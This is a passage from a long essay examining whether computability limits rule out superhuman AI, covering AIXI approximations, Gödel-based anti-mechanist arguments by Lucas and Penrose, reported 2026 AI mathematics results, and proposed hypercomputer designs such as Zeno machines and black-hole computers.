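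On this view, a large model trained on the internet is a limited approximation of the ideal that improves with scale, and planning software adds what prediction alone lacks. Hutter and Legg co-wrote the DeepMind report, so they have an interest in their theory's success. Even so, the report describes the argument as incomplete and lists weaknesses of current models, including difficulty learning continually and planning reliably. Ebtekar and colleagues, including Hutter, see some evidence that the best current systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction.

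However, the word "approximate" can mislead. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg's 2018 finding that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates how much harm a small shortfall can do. Suppose a training sequence has a one-in-a-million chance of opening in a certain way, and a predictor matches the ideal except that it guesses blindly for 1,000 bits after that opening. Its average penalty would rise by at most 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 bits, but in a world that always opens that way, it would make 1,000 blind guesses.

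Li and Teng prove that the extra error in a particular world can grow in proportion to 2^K, where K is the world's complexity, and that this is close to the worst case. If worlds appear as often as they did in training, the average extra error stays about as small as the shortfall in training. Developers can also protect a rare but important kind of task by giving it a larger share of the training data. An approximation can therefore still perform well on the work people do, although it loses the guarantee for every possible world.

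### Strong predictors are complicated

Legg showed that no short, elegant and computable program can predict almost everything. For any computable predictor, his flipping construction produces a sequence that the predictor cannot learn, and that sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must have a complexity of at least about n bits.

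He also proved that such predictors exist for every n, using a construction that runs on a finite machine without solving the halting problem. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that keep printing for ever. The predictor has h built in. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have printed enough, then predicts from one that matches the data. After enough data, those h are exactly the ones that never stop printing, and from some point on the predictor is always right. For n = 1,000, h has at most 302 digits. Having that number removes the need for an infinite computer for all programs up to that length, but no general method exists for finding it.

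The sequences that require a complicated predictor are extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that a single short program eventually learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to generate. The obstacle is running time, because by the 100th bit this program takes about 10^60 steps for each prediction.

Legg's last result is that, beyond a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, no one can prove within a given system of mathematics that a particular program learns to predict every sequence up to that level. He concludes that people will have to build very general predictors mainly by experiment, much as developers now build language models.

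### Does the maximum matter?

The unreachable maximum would rule out superhuman AI only if human ability were so close to it that no computable agent could fall between the two, and nothing in the theory suggests that. In chess, for example, nobody has worked out perfect play, which would mean searching an astronomically large tree of positions, but computers have beaten world champions since 1997.

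If a program can simulate a human brain, people can't run AIXI either, and Legg's construction also gives, for each person, a computable sequence of bits that the person would guess wrong every time. Someone who denies that a program can simulate a brain may think these limits don't apply to people, but that claim needs a separate argument about the mind, which AIXI does not provide.

Leike and Hutter note that an agent with a fixed number of turns has only finitely many different policies, so a finite program can contain the best one. That program exists only in a mathematical sense, like Ned Block's table of conversations. No computer can work out the best policy for every possible lifetime.

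### The perfect-simulation argument

Most people who say that superintelligence needs infinite computing have never heard of AIXI. James La Forte, in *Why Artificial Superintelligence May Be Fundamentally Impossible*, gives a common version of their argument:

1. A superintelligence would produce correct knowledge without testing it in the real world.
2. To do that, it would need a simulation of the world that is 100% accurate.
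3. Any finite limit on computing might leave out something the simulation needed, so perfect accuracy takes infinite computing.
4. Infinite computing is impossible.

Premise two deserves to be taken seriously, since a new material often behaves differently from the calculations because of some property that nobody thought to include. An AI that may have missed something has to test its answers, as human researchers do. La Forte concludes that such an AI, which he calls "supercharged general intelligence", would be a faster version of what already exists.

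He compares that kind of AI to millions of the smartest people in a field working around the clock, and he thinks it is not far away. But a machine that matched this description in every field could pass the test set by Genewein and colleagues, which involves only tens of thousands of experts. He uses "superintelligence" to mean something closer to omniscience, so premise one fails under the definitions used here. If one laboratory finds a new alloy after 50 trials and another needs 1,000, the first is better at finding alloys, even though neither has perfect simulations.

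Premise three sets the wrong requirement. By Bekenstein's limit, an exact description of a finite region would be enormous but finite. However, a computer inside the world has no room for a complete copy of the world, which includes the computer itself. It would also face the measurement problem that Landgrebe and Smith raise, which more computing cannot solve.

Accurate prediction rarely needs so much detail. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but we can predict that squeezing it slowly into half the space, at the same temperature, will roughly double the pressure. If every large event depended on the position of every atom, nothing smaller than the universe could predict those events. Li (2026) argues in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that any agent with finite memory and energy has to group a vast number of detailed states under a few useful descriptions.

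Li adds that too much detail would prevent learning, because an agent learns what an action does by seeing similar situations more than once. There are about 10^301 possible pictures of just 1,000 pixels, each black or white. If they were all equally likely, the chance of seeing any one of them twice among ten billion would be less than one in 10^281. An agent that treated every picture as unique would never find a pattern, so intelligence depends partly on discarding most of the detail.

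### How far ahead anyone can see

In chaotic systems such as the weather, though, small details do matter, because errors grow exponentially. If errors double every period, an initial error e becomes e × 2^n after n periods. The forecast lasts until that reaches the largest error anyone can tolerate, E, so its range is

n = log₂(E / e).

A thousandfold better measurement divides e by 1,000 and adds log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 periods. A millionfold improvement adds about 20.

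Suppose temperature errors double every two days, the initial error is 0.1 °C, and a forecast is useless once the error reaches 3.2 °C. The error reaches that limit after five doublings, or ten days. With measurements a thousand times more accurate, the forecast would last about 30 days. A forecast for a single day a year ahead would need an initial error below 10^-54 of a degree. In the real atmosphere the smallest disturbances grow fastest, so better measurements would extend the forecast even less.

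More computing helps at first. A finer simulation adds fewer errors, and better analysis can extract a more accurate starting point from the same instruments. Once the simulation's errors are much smaller than the measurement errors, more computing improves the forecast almost not at all. With the same thermometers, an infinitely fast computer's forecasts would stop being accurate at nearly the same time as those of a very good computer. Genewein and colleagues list the finite precision of measurement among the limits on any superintelligence, and people face the same limit.

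Past that horizon, a forecaster can still estimate probabilities. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A superhuman forecaster would beat human experts by estimating these probabilities more accurately, without ever being certain.

An AI that can retry failed steps doesn't need near-perfect foresight to carry out a long plan, contrary to a subtler version of the perfect-simulation argument. Without retries, a plan with 100 steps, each 99% likely to work, has only a 37% chance of success (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). But if each failed step allows one more independent attempt, the chance that both attempts fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the whole plan succeeds about 99% of the time. Foresight matters more for steps that allow no second attempt. For the rest, checking the result and trying again is far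 easier than predicting everything in advance.

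## Arguments that minds do what no computer can

If a program can simulate a brain, people share the limits of computers, and a machine can outperform them without being perfect. Some philosophers and physicists deny that any program can simulate a brain. They think human thought does something no Turing machine can, so a finite computer could never fully match people, let alone surpass them. Their main evidence is a theorem about arithmetic that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

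### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof precise enough for a program to check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in its usual modern form, is that every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has some arithmetical statement it can neither prove nor disprove.

Gödel gave every formula and proof a number, so that statements about numbers could also describe proofs. He then constructed an arithmetical sentence, G, that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, it would also prove that it proves G, because checking a proof is a routine calculation that the system can reproduce. But that is the negation of G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, and since G amounts to that claim, G is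 true.

The halting problem leads to a similar result. Suppose a formal system proved only true statements and could settle, for every program, whether that program stops. A computer could then determine whether any given program stops by listing the system's proofs until it reached the answer. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such system exists.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem adds that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

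### From arithmetic to the mind

John Lucas turned the theorem against machines in 1961, and Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In steps:

1. Suppose a computer program can do all the mathematics that a human mathematician can.
2. The arithmetical statements it can establish are then the theorems of some formal system, F.
3. F is consistent, because a careful mathematician does not contradict herself.
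4. F therefore cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, G(F).
5. The mathematician can follow Gödel's proof and see that G(F) is true.
6. So she can do something that the program cannot, which contradicts step 1.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the argument using Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, saying that people can often see that a formal system is consistent, which the system itself cannot prove. The argument applies to every program, however large or fast, so if it worked, more chips and electricity would not help. Penrose concludes that the brain must use undiscovered physics, which he looks for in quantum effects.

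The trouble is in step 5. Gödel's proof shows that G(F) is true *if F is consistent*, and F can normally prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G(F) is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and often she can't.

Suppose F consists of the usual axioms of arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about whole numbers that a finite calculation would refute if it were false. F is therefore consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true, and in 2025 nobody knew whether it was. Any logician could have written out G(F), but none could have seen whether it was true. A formal system that captured everything one person could prove would presumably be far longer and harder to judge.

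Step 3 is doubtful as well. Gottlob Frege, Alonzo Church and Willard Quine, who were among the greatest logicians of their time, each published a system that turned out to be inconsistent. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map convinced mathematicians for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Turing said in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", but the theorems do not limit a machine that sometimes gets things wrong.

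Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that what counts is what they would accept after enough reflection. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) applies a version of this idea to machines that may withdraw earlier statements, counting only the statements they never withdraw. It shows that Gödel's incompleteness results extend to these machines, so a program can't avoid incompleteness just by correcting its mistakes. This doesn't show that people can avoid it.

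Lucas also thought that no repair to F would let it match the mind. If someone adds F's consistency as a new axiom, the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence, as *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) explains, and the mathematician can point to that one. But a program can also write out the next Gödel sentence, because doing so is routine.

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) goes further and argues that a machine can establish its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem concerns a single sentence that covers every possible proof at once. The paper argues that establishing consistency requires only a method that takes any given proof and shows that it does not end in a contradiction. Ordinary arithmetic can verify such a method for its own proofs. A follower of Lucas could answer that the single sentence is still true and still unprovable, so this objection, unlike the earlier ones, depends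 on what one thinks consistency means.

### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could settle. He leaned towards the first option but did not think the theorem established it. He allowed that the mind might be equivalent to a finite machine that cannot fully understand its own workings.

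Later logicians made this possibility precise. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) describes a result by Timothy Carlson about an idealised mathematician who knows only truths. She can know, without contradiction, that she is some Turing machine, but she cannot know which one. In the same way, someone can know that one ticket in a raffle will win without knowing which one.

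Either-or conclusions of this kind are no obstacle to superhuman AI. If some problems are beyond all human proof, a machine can outperform people without solving them. People also do not have to recognise the machine as their equal by reading its program. Developers of language models already train programs whose abilities they discover only by testing.

### Penrose's second attempt

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a subtler argument, which is meant to work without seeing that F is consistent. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes its central step. Penrose supposes that he is F. Let F′ be everything F can establish with that supposition as an extra premise. He trusts his own reasoning, so he infers that F′ is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. It follows that G(F′) is true and that F′ cannot prove it. But he has just derived G(F′) from the supposition that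 he is F, so F′ should be able to prove it. He concludes that he is not F.

*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* calls Penrose's argument the most promising one for the claim that minds surpass machines. It needs a theory in which a sentence can be about the truth of any sentence, including itself, and such theories are prone to paradox. The argument fails in DTK, one of the leading candidates for such a theory.

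The philosopher David Chalmers gave a simpler diagnosis in 1995. He thinks the faulty assumption is that we know our own reasoning to be sound, because this leads to a contradiction even without any assumptions about machines. Informally, let S be the sentence "I will never establish S by sound reasoning." If I established S by sound reasoning, S would be true, and then I would not have established it. So I will never establish S by sound reasoning, which is what S says. But if I know that my reasoning is sound, I have just established S by sound reasoning, which contradicts S.

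A person who claims to know her own soundness therefore faces this problem whether or not she is a computer. The sensible response is to trust her reasoning in general while admitting that some of it may be wrong, but then she no longer has the certainty that Penrose's argument requires.

Sympathisers have tried to repair the argument. In *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018), an experimenter gives a person the specification of a Turing machine T and asks for a statement that the person asserts to be true, assuming T computes them. This version doesn't use Gödel's theorem, but any argument of this type gives a procedure for turning a machine's specification into a sentence, and a machine can follow that procedure. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* concludes that Penrose's argument must contain an error, without identifying it. It also cites the logician Peter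 Koellner, who thinks the argument's problems probably can't be resolved even if people are perfectly sound. The philosopher Wrigley, in *Gödel and the nature of the mind*, argues that the incompleteness theorems do not show that the mind is not a computer.

### Bringsjord's hypercomputing minds

The philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord argues more directly that people are hypercomputers. His *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation* (2009) offers two pieces of empirical evidence. First, René Descartes predicted in 1637 that no machine would ever use language as people do or act sensibly in every situation life presents, and Bringsjord said in 2009 that the prediction still stood. Second, mathematicians define and reason about functions that no Turing machine can compute, using notation that the languages of Turing machines cannot directly express.

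Several years of chatbots have made Descartes's prediction about language look much weaker, though people still dispute his prediction that no machine could act sensibly in every situation. The evidence from mathematics shows that people can reason about uncomputable functions, but not that they can compute them. For example, a person can prove that the halting problem is unsolvable without being able to solve it. A computer can check that proof, because it consists of finitely many symbols, regardless of what they refer to.

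In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues published a more ambitious argument, based on the "busy beaver" problem. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before stopping. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem. Any n-state machine still running after BB(n) steps will never stop.

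People have found the first few values of the busy beaver function, BB(n), and Bringsjord and his colleagues argue that if people can find BB(n), they can eventually find BB(n + 1). It would follow by induction that people can find every value, which no Turing machine can do. But there is little reason to believe the inductive step. An online collaboration settled the fifth value in 2024 with the help of programs that sorted through millions of machines. Once n reaches several hundred, the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, cannot determine BB(n). To continue, people would need new axioms and some way of knowing that those axioms were true.

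Bringsjord uses the idea of hypercomputing minds to argue against superintelligence. He and two co-authors presented this argument in 2012 as a possibility that nobody has ruled out. Suppose that people are more powerful than Turing machines, that AI systems are Turing machines, and that a Turing machine could also carry out the process by which people or machines create AI. Then, they say, AI can never reach the human level, so no chain of AI systems building better ones can pass it.

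Even if the first supposition is true, the last one can fail. Building a device doesn't require being able to compute its output. A robot that only follows a program could assemble a Geiger counter, whose clicks come at random times that no program can generate. If physics allowed hypercomputers, a robot might assemble one from instructions. And a mind with one uncomputable ability could still be worse than a computer at everything else. The argument depends almost entirely on the premise about people, and the evidence for that premise is poor.

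### Wiedermann and the class Σ2

The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann published a different argument from computability in 2012. He models a mind as a system that interacts endlessly with its surroundings while its hardware and software can change. He argues that such systems can compute more than Turing machines can and that they form an infinite hierarchy, with superintelligence at any level above the human one. He puts the upper bound of human-level intelligence at a class of problems called Σ2.

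Logicians sort unsolvable problems by how often their statements alternate between "there is" and "for all". "Program P stops" means that there is a step at which P stops, and one can check any given step by running P that far. Statements with this form belong to Σ1. "P prints only finitely many symbols" is more complicated. It means that there is a step such that, for all later steps, P prints nothing. Σ2 contains the statements of the form

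there is an x such that, for all y, R(x, y),

where a program can check R for any particular x and y. Some of these problems are so hard that even a device that answered every halting question could not solve them.

A process that never ends can reach Σ2 in a certain sense. Suppose a computer runs P while displaying YES, and flashes NO whenever P prints a symbol. The display eventually settles on YES if P prints only finitely many symbols, and never settles if P keeps printing forever. The display is right "in the limit", though no one watching can ever be sure that the last NO has passed. E. M. Gold and Hilary Putnam described such trial-and-error machines in 1965, and Bringsjord lists them among the first hypercomputers. But an ordinary computer with enough memory can run the display program, so if settling in the limit counts as solving a problem, computers can do it as well as minds can.

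Wiedermann argues that exponential growth in computing power would not be enough, because Σ2 includes problems whose difficulty grows faster than any computable function. The busy beaver numbers, BB(n), grow that fast. Computing power that doubles every year is proportional to 2^t after t years. Since 2^t is computable, BB(t) eventually far exceeds it.

No computer can keep up with BB(t), but people can't either. In Wiedermann's model, Σ2 is only an upper bound on human intelligence. Σ2 also includes problems as easy as adding two numbers, so the bound doesn't show that people can solve every problem in it. To pass the human level, a machine has to do better than people at the problems people solve, and nobody has ever solved all the problems in Σ2.

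Others also claim that interaction lets minds do what no computer can. *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) argues that a system that interacts with its environment can exceed any machine specified completely in advance. *Superrecursive Features of Interactive Computation* (2007) identifies five sources of power that could let interactive systems compute functions that no Turing machine can compute.

Outside information can certainly help in principle. Legg's predictor for all programs of up to 1,000 bits needs one number of at most 302 digits that no general method can find. If the world supplied that number, a finite machine could use it. So everything depends on what the surroundings supply:

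- If the surroundings are computable, one larger Turing machine can simulate the system and its surroundings together. Nothing uncomputable happens.
- If the surroundings are random, they supply sequences that no program could have generated. But random bits don't solve unsolvable problems. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that a machine flipping fair coins can reliably compute only what a machine without coins can compute.
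- If the surroundings somehow contain the answers to uncomputable questions, a system that reads them gains real extra power. There is no evidence that ordinary human surroundings do, and it is hard to see how anyone would recognise the answers.

A computer with a camera and an internet connection receives input from the same world in all three cases. *Beyond Turing Machines* acknowledges that ordinary computers, suitably equipped, could also exceed any machine fixed in advance. Its result compares open systems with sealed ones, and a modern AI system is open if its developers keep retraining it.

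### Can a machine build its superior?

Bringsjord concludes that machines cannot build anything above their own level. Alexander reaches a similar conclusion more carefully in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, without assuming that minds are uncomputable. He imagines programs in an empty room that do nothing but list facts forever. Everything they know is true, and they know all its logical consequences.

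Alexander ranks these agents by the largest infinite numbers they can name. These numbers are ordinals, which continue the whole numbers beyond the finite. After 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω·2, ω² and larger ordinals. He represents ordinals with programs that print other programs. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. A program that prints that one stands for 1, and a program that prints the program for 1 stands for 2. A program that goes on forever, printing the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, stands for ω. In general, each program stands for the smallest ordinal larger than the ordinals of all the programs it prints.

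Alexander defines an agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal named by a program the agent knows to be valid. Naming larger ordinals takes new ideas, because every naming method eventually reaches a limit and no program can list exactly the valid names.

He then proves that if agent A knows the code of agent B, and knows that everything B knows is true, A ranks above B. The proof is short:

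1. A writes a new program that runs B and prints every program that B knows to be a valid name.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that everything the new program prints is valid.
3. By the definition of a valid name, A therefore knows that the new program is valid too.
4. The new program stands for the smallest ordinal above all those B can name, which is B's own level of intelligence. A can name that ordinal, so A's level is higher.

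It follows that no agent can know both its own code and its own truthfulness, since it would then outrank itself. William Reinhardt had already proved this in 1985, and it is closely related to Carlson's mathematician who cannot know which machine she is. There also cannot be an endless chain of agents in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next, because a descending sequence of ordinals must end.

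Alexander offers this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. A designer presumably knows the code of what it designs, and wants its creation to believe only mathematical truths. If the designer also knows that it has succeeded, its creation ranks below it. He doesn't think this rules out an explosion. For instance, two machines could each write half of a third machine's code and keep that half secret from each other. Neither would know the whole code, so the third machine could rank above both.

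Real designers are also unlikely to meet the condition about truthfulness. The engineers who train a language model have its code, but they have no guarantee that every mathematical statement it makes is true. They find out how good it is by testing it. A machine that designed its successor in this way would not meet the theorem's conditions, so the successor could rank above it.

Learning also weakens the conclusion. Alexander notes that a new machine will have made only finitely many observations at any time, so one could tell its designer what they were. But the designer would then know more than it did when it built the machine, and the question is whether the machine can surpass the designer that built it.

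The ranking also ignores speed. An agent has unlimited time to list its facts, so a copy that runs a million times faster has the same rank. But the definition from Genewein and colleagues requires a superintelligence to beat tens of thousands of experts within a limited time. A machine could pass that test by building more and faster copies of itself, even if none of them ever named a larger ordinal.

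### The mathematics of 2026

If mathematicians rely on an insight that no program can have, computers should do badly at the hardest problems in mathematics, and for decades they did. But in 2026 AI systems solved many problems that people had failed to solve, including the Riemann hypothesis.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, certified the proof the next day. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints their joint statement. The two communities used two separate tools to compare the theorem in Alpöge's code with the standard statement of the hypothesis,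 and ran the proof through several independently written checkers.

The comparison was necessary because a checker confirms only what the code states. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean proof for an earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

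Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas to the Riemann proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarises his account. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov relied on a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how long the series had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. So the machine supplied crucial steps that the mathematician did not have.

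Other results from 2026 involved less human help. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of these open problems. Genewein and colleagues note that many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs.

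In August, Claude spent eleven days translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic says that people wrote no mathematics for it except the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally commented on priorities. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed the original proof in the 1990s, so this shows sustained independent work more than discovery. The same month, Claude tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, but it found a new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis describes. Anthropic calls this result an unintended by-product of the original request.

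Finding proofs was always computable in principle. A program that printed every possible string of symbols in order and checked each one would eventually find a proof of any provable theorem, but the search would be hopelessly long in practice. With only ten choices for each symbol, there are 10^1000 strings of 1,000 symbols, and the Riemann proof has 17 million lines. Claude must have narrowed the search enormously, which on Penrose's account takes insight. The results are strong evidence that a finite machine can narrow the search in this way.

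They also illustrate Turing's point about infallibility. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts AI models, which are statistical and make mistakes, with Lean's checker, which follows strict logical rules. The model proposes proofs and the checker rejects the invalid ones. Such a system does not need to be consistent in everything it suggests, and the same is true of a mathematician whose colleagues catch mistakes.

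The logical form of the Gödel argument is unchanged. Lean's rules are a formal system, and every theorem it accepts is provable in that system, including the Riemann hypothesis. If the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is still unprovable in it. Two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, but that result assumes set theory. Gödel's second theorem makes some outside assumption of this kind unavoidable. Mathematicians also have to trust set theory without proving it consistent from nothing, so the need for trust doesn't separate people from machines. The Gödel argument fails because of the objection about knowing one's own consistency, which was just as strong before 2026.

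No prominent defender of Penrose seems to have answered the 2026 proofs in detail. In May, an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. ejhong then guessed, in *The Erdos Unit Distance Problem and Penrose "Understanding"*, that Penrose would not change his mind. The post quotes an AI model's suggestion that, if Penrose is right, the uncomputable part of thought may be very small. That part might include inventing new frameworks and directly grasping that something is true, while most paid work and possibly most mathematics would be computable.

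This would preserve Penrose's position but make it much less relevant to superhuman AI. If most work is computable, a finite machine could surpass people at nearly all of it, and the uncomputable part would matter only if some important task depended on it.

Inventing new theories is the best candidate for a task that minds can do and no computer can. In October, a month before the Riemann proof, the mathematician Peter Scholze said that AI had solved problems but had not developed a new theory, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Peter Scholze will Lösung mathematischer Probleme nicht der KI überlassen* (2026). Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis combined many ideas that people had already toyed with. His first impression of the November proof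 was that it used something completely different. The Fields medallist James Maynard pointed out in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no one yet fully understands the November proof. It may therefore take months to find out how new its ideas are.

In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) argues that the real product of mathematics has always been human understanding rather than proofs. On that view, a proof nobody understands leaves much of the work undone. This claim is about the purpose of mathematics, so it doesn't imply any limit on what a machine can work out.

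Success in mathematics may also not carry over to other work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Such a model would not be superhuman at nearly everything, but its weakness would not support Lucas or Penrose, because they argue that computers must fall short specifically in mathematics.

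## Could a machine that computes infinitely much be built?

Human thought doesn't seem to need infinite computing, but an AI might benefit from it. For example, a device that answered every halting question could run a near-optimal version of AIXI. Researchers have proposed several designs for such devices, and all of them need something infinite.

### Ever faster steps

An accelerating Turing machine, also called a Zeno machine, completes each step in half the time of the one before. If the first step takes one minute, the machine completes infinitely many steps in two minutes. It is named after the Greek philosopher Zeno, who divided a journey into infinitely many ever shorter parts in his paradoxes.

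Suppose a program tests the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. A Zeno machine could apply its recipe for the halting problem to this program. If the answer square still held a 0 after two minutes, the user would know that the conjecture was true.

The philosopher Oron Shagrir objects that the machine's rules determine its state at every moment before the two-minute mark, but not at the mark itself. The answer square changes at most once, so it has an obvious final value. A square that switched between 0 and 1 at every step would have no obvious final value, so the designer would have to invent a rule to set one.

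Physics is a bigger obstacle. The 151st step would have to take less than the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, and no accepted theory describes what happens on that scale. In quantum mechanics, the faster a system changes from one distinct state to another, the more energy it needs. Each step takes half as long as the one before, so the minimum energy doubles every time. Before the two minutes were up, the machine would have so much energy in such a small space that it would collapse into a black hole.

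Even if Zeno machines could be built, none could tell, for every Zeno machine, whether it will stop, because the argument about H and Q applies to them too. Potgieter (2004) stresses in *Zeno machines and hypercomputation* that every reasonable model of computing seems to have its own halting problem.

### Infinitely precise numbers

In 1995 the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann described a hypercomputer that takes its steps at an ordinary pace. It is a neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Siegelmann's network has finitely many units, but its weights can have infinitely many digits.

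As a simplified example, suppose we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give a network a weight w between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if program n stops and 0 if it does not. The network can double w and check whether the result is at least 1. If so, the first digit is 1 and the network subtracts 1; otherwise the first digit is 0. It then repeats these steps on the remaining number to get the second digit. After n rounds it has the nth digit, which shows whether program n stops.

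Each doubling also doubles any error in w. If w is off by one part in a billion, the digits become meaningless after about 30 rounds. One of the most precise measurements ever made, of the electron's magnetism, is accurate to roughly one part in 10^13, or only about 43 binary digits. Noise in the circuit would also limit the precision. A region of finite size and energy can hold only finitely many bits, so no physical object could store all the digits of w.

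The opinion article *Hypercomputation* explains that if the weights are ratios of whole numbers, the network can compute no more than a Turing machine can. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for analog computers, which represent numbers by continuous quantities such as voltages. If a computation has to survive arbitrarily small disturbances, analog machines can compute exactly what Turing machines can. The paper adds that the precision an analog machine must maintain corresponds to the memory of a Turing machine, so requiring infinite precision is like requiring infinite memory.

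AI developers have moved toward lower numerical precision. They often store each of a language model's weights in 16 bits or fewer, because the model then runs faster and works almost as well.

### Endless time near a black hole

A computer can also have more time to run than its user spends waiting, without speeding up. According to general relativity, a clock's rate depends on its motion and the gravity around it. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, the difference between two clocks can be infinite. The computer runs forever by its own clock, but after a finite wait the user reaches a point where signals from every part of that run can arrive.

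Etesi and Németi (2002), in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, found such a point inside a rotating black hole. Their design works as follows:

1. A computer orbits the black hole and runs the program in question. It sends out a flash of light only if the program stops.
2. The user falls into the black hole on a path that avoids the singularity, where the theory breaks down.
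3. After a finite time by her own clock, she reaches an inner horizon. Any flash that the computer ever sends can reach her by then.
4. If she has seen no flash, the program never stops.

Etesi and Németi suggest using this machine to check that the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent. The computer would list every theorem and send a flash if it found a contradiction. A later version from Németi's group leaves the computer on Earth and lets the user escape from the black hole afterwards. *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2019) reports that the group has suggested people might build it one day.

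Besides infinite time, the computer would need ever more memory, because a computer with fixed memory eventually repeats itself. It would also need energy and spare parts to run forever. Participants in the online discussion *Can somebody explain this to me?* point out that the computer also gives off heat. Infinite heat could reach the user in a finite time, which would change the spacetime that the design depends on. *The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) notes that the design conflicts with cosmic censorship, Roger Penrose's unproved conjecture that nature does not expose regions where the past fails to determine what happens next.

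Quantum theory, which Etesi and Németi's design leaves out, raises more problems. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, point out that black holes slowly evaporate, so the computer could not orbit one forever. Surrounding the black hole with radiation at its own temperature could prevent this, but the computer would sit in that radiation too. Particles energetic enough to destroy a sturdy computer are exponentially rare in such radiation, so it could last a long time, but over an infinite time one is almost certain to arrive. The user would also probably burn up at the inner horizon.

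Finite gains are still possible. In empty space, a user can accelerate away while the computer coasts along a path that meets hers again later. By Borsten and Kim's formula, the computer's time is longer than the user's by a factor of

2 sinh(x/2) / x, where x = aτ/c.

Here a is her acceleration, τ the time on her own clock and c the speed of light. If she accelerates as fast as a falling object on Earth for ten years on her clock, x is about 10.3 and the factor is about 17, so the computer runs for about 169 years. Accelerating harder increases the gain, but it also makes empty space seem hot to her, and she can survive only so much heat, so the gain is finite after any finite time.

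This analysis is not conclusive because parts of it rest on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity. But it shows that a design can be consistent with one well-tested theory and still fail once another is taken into account.

### Every whole number at once

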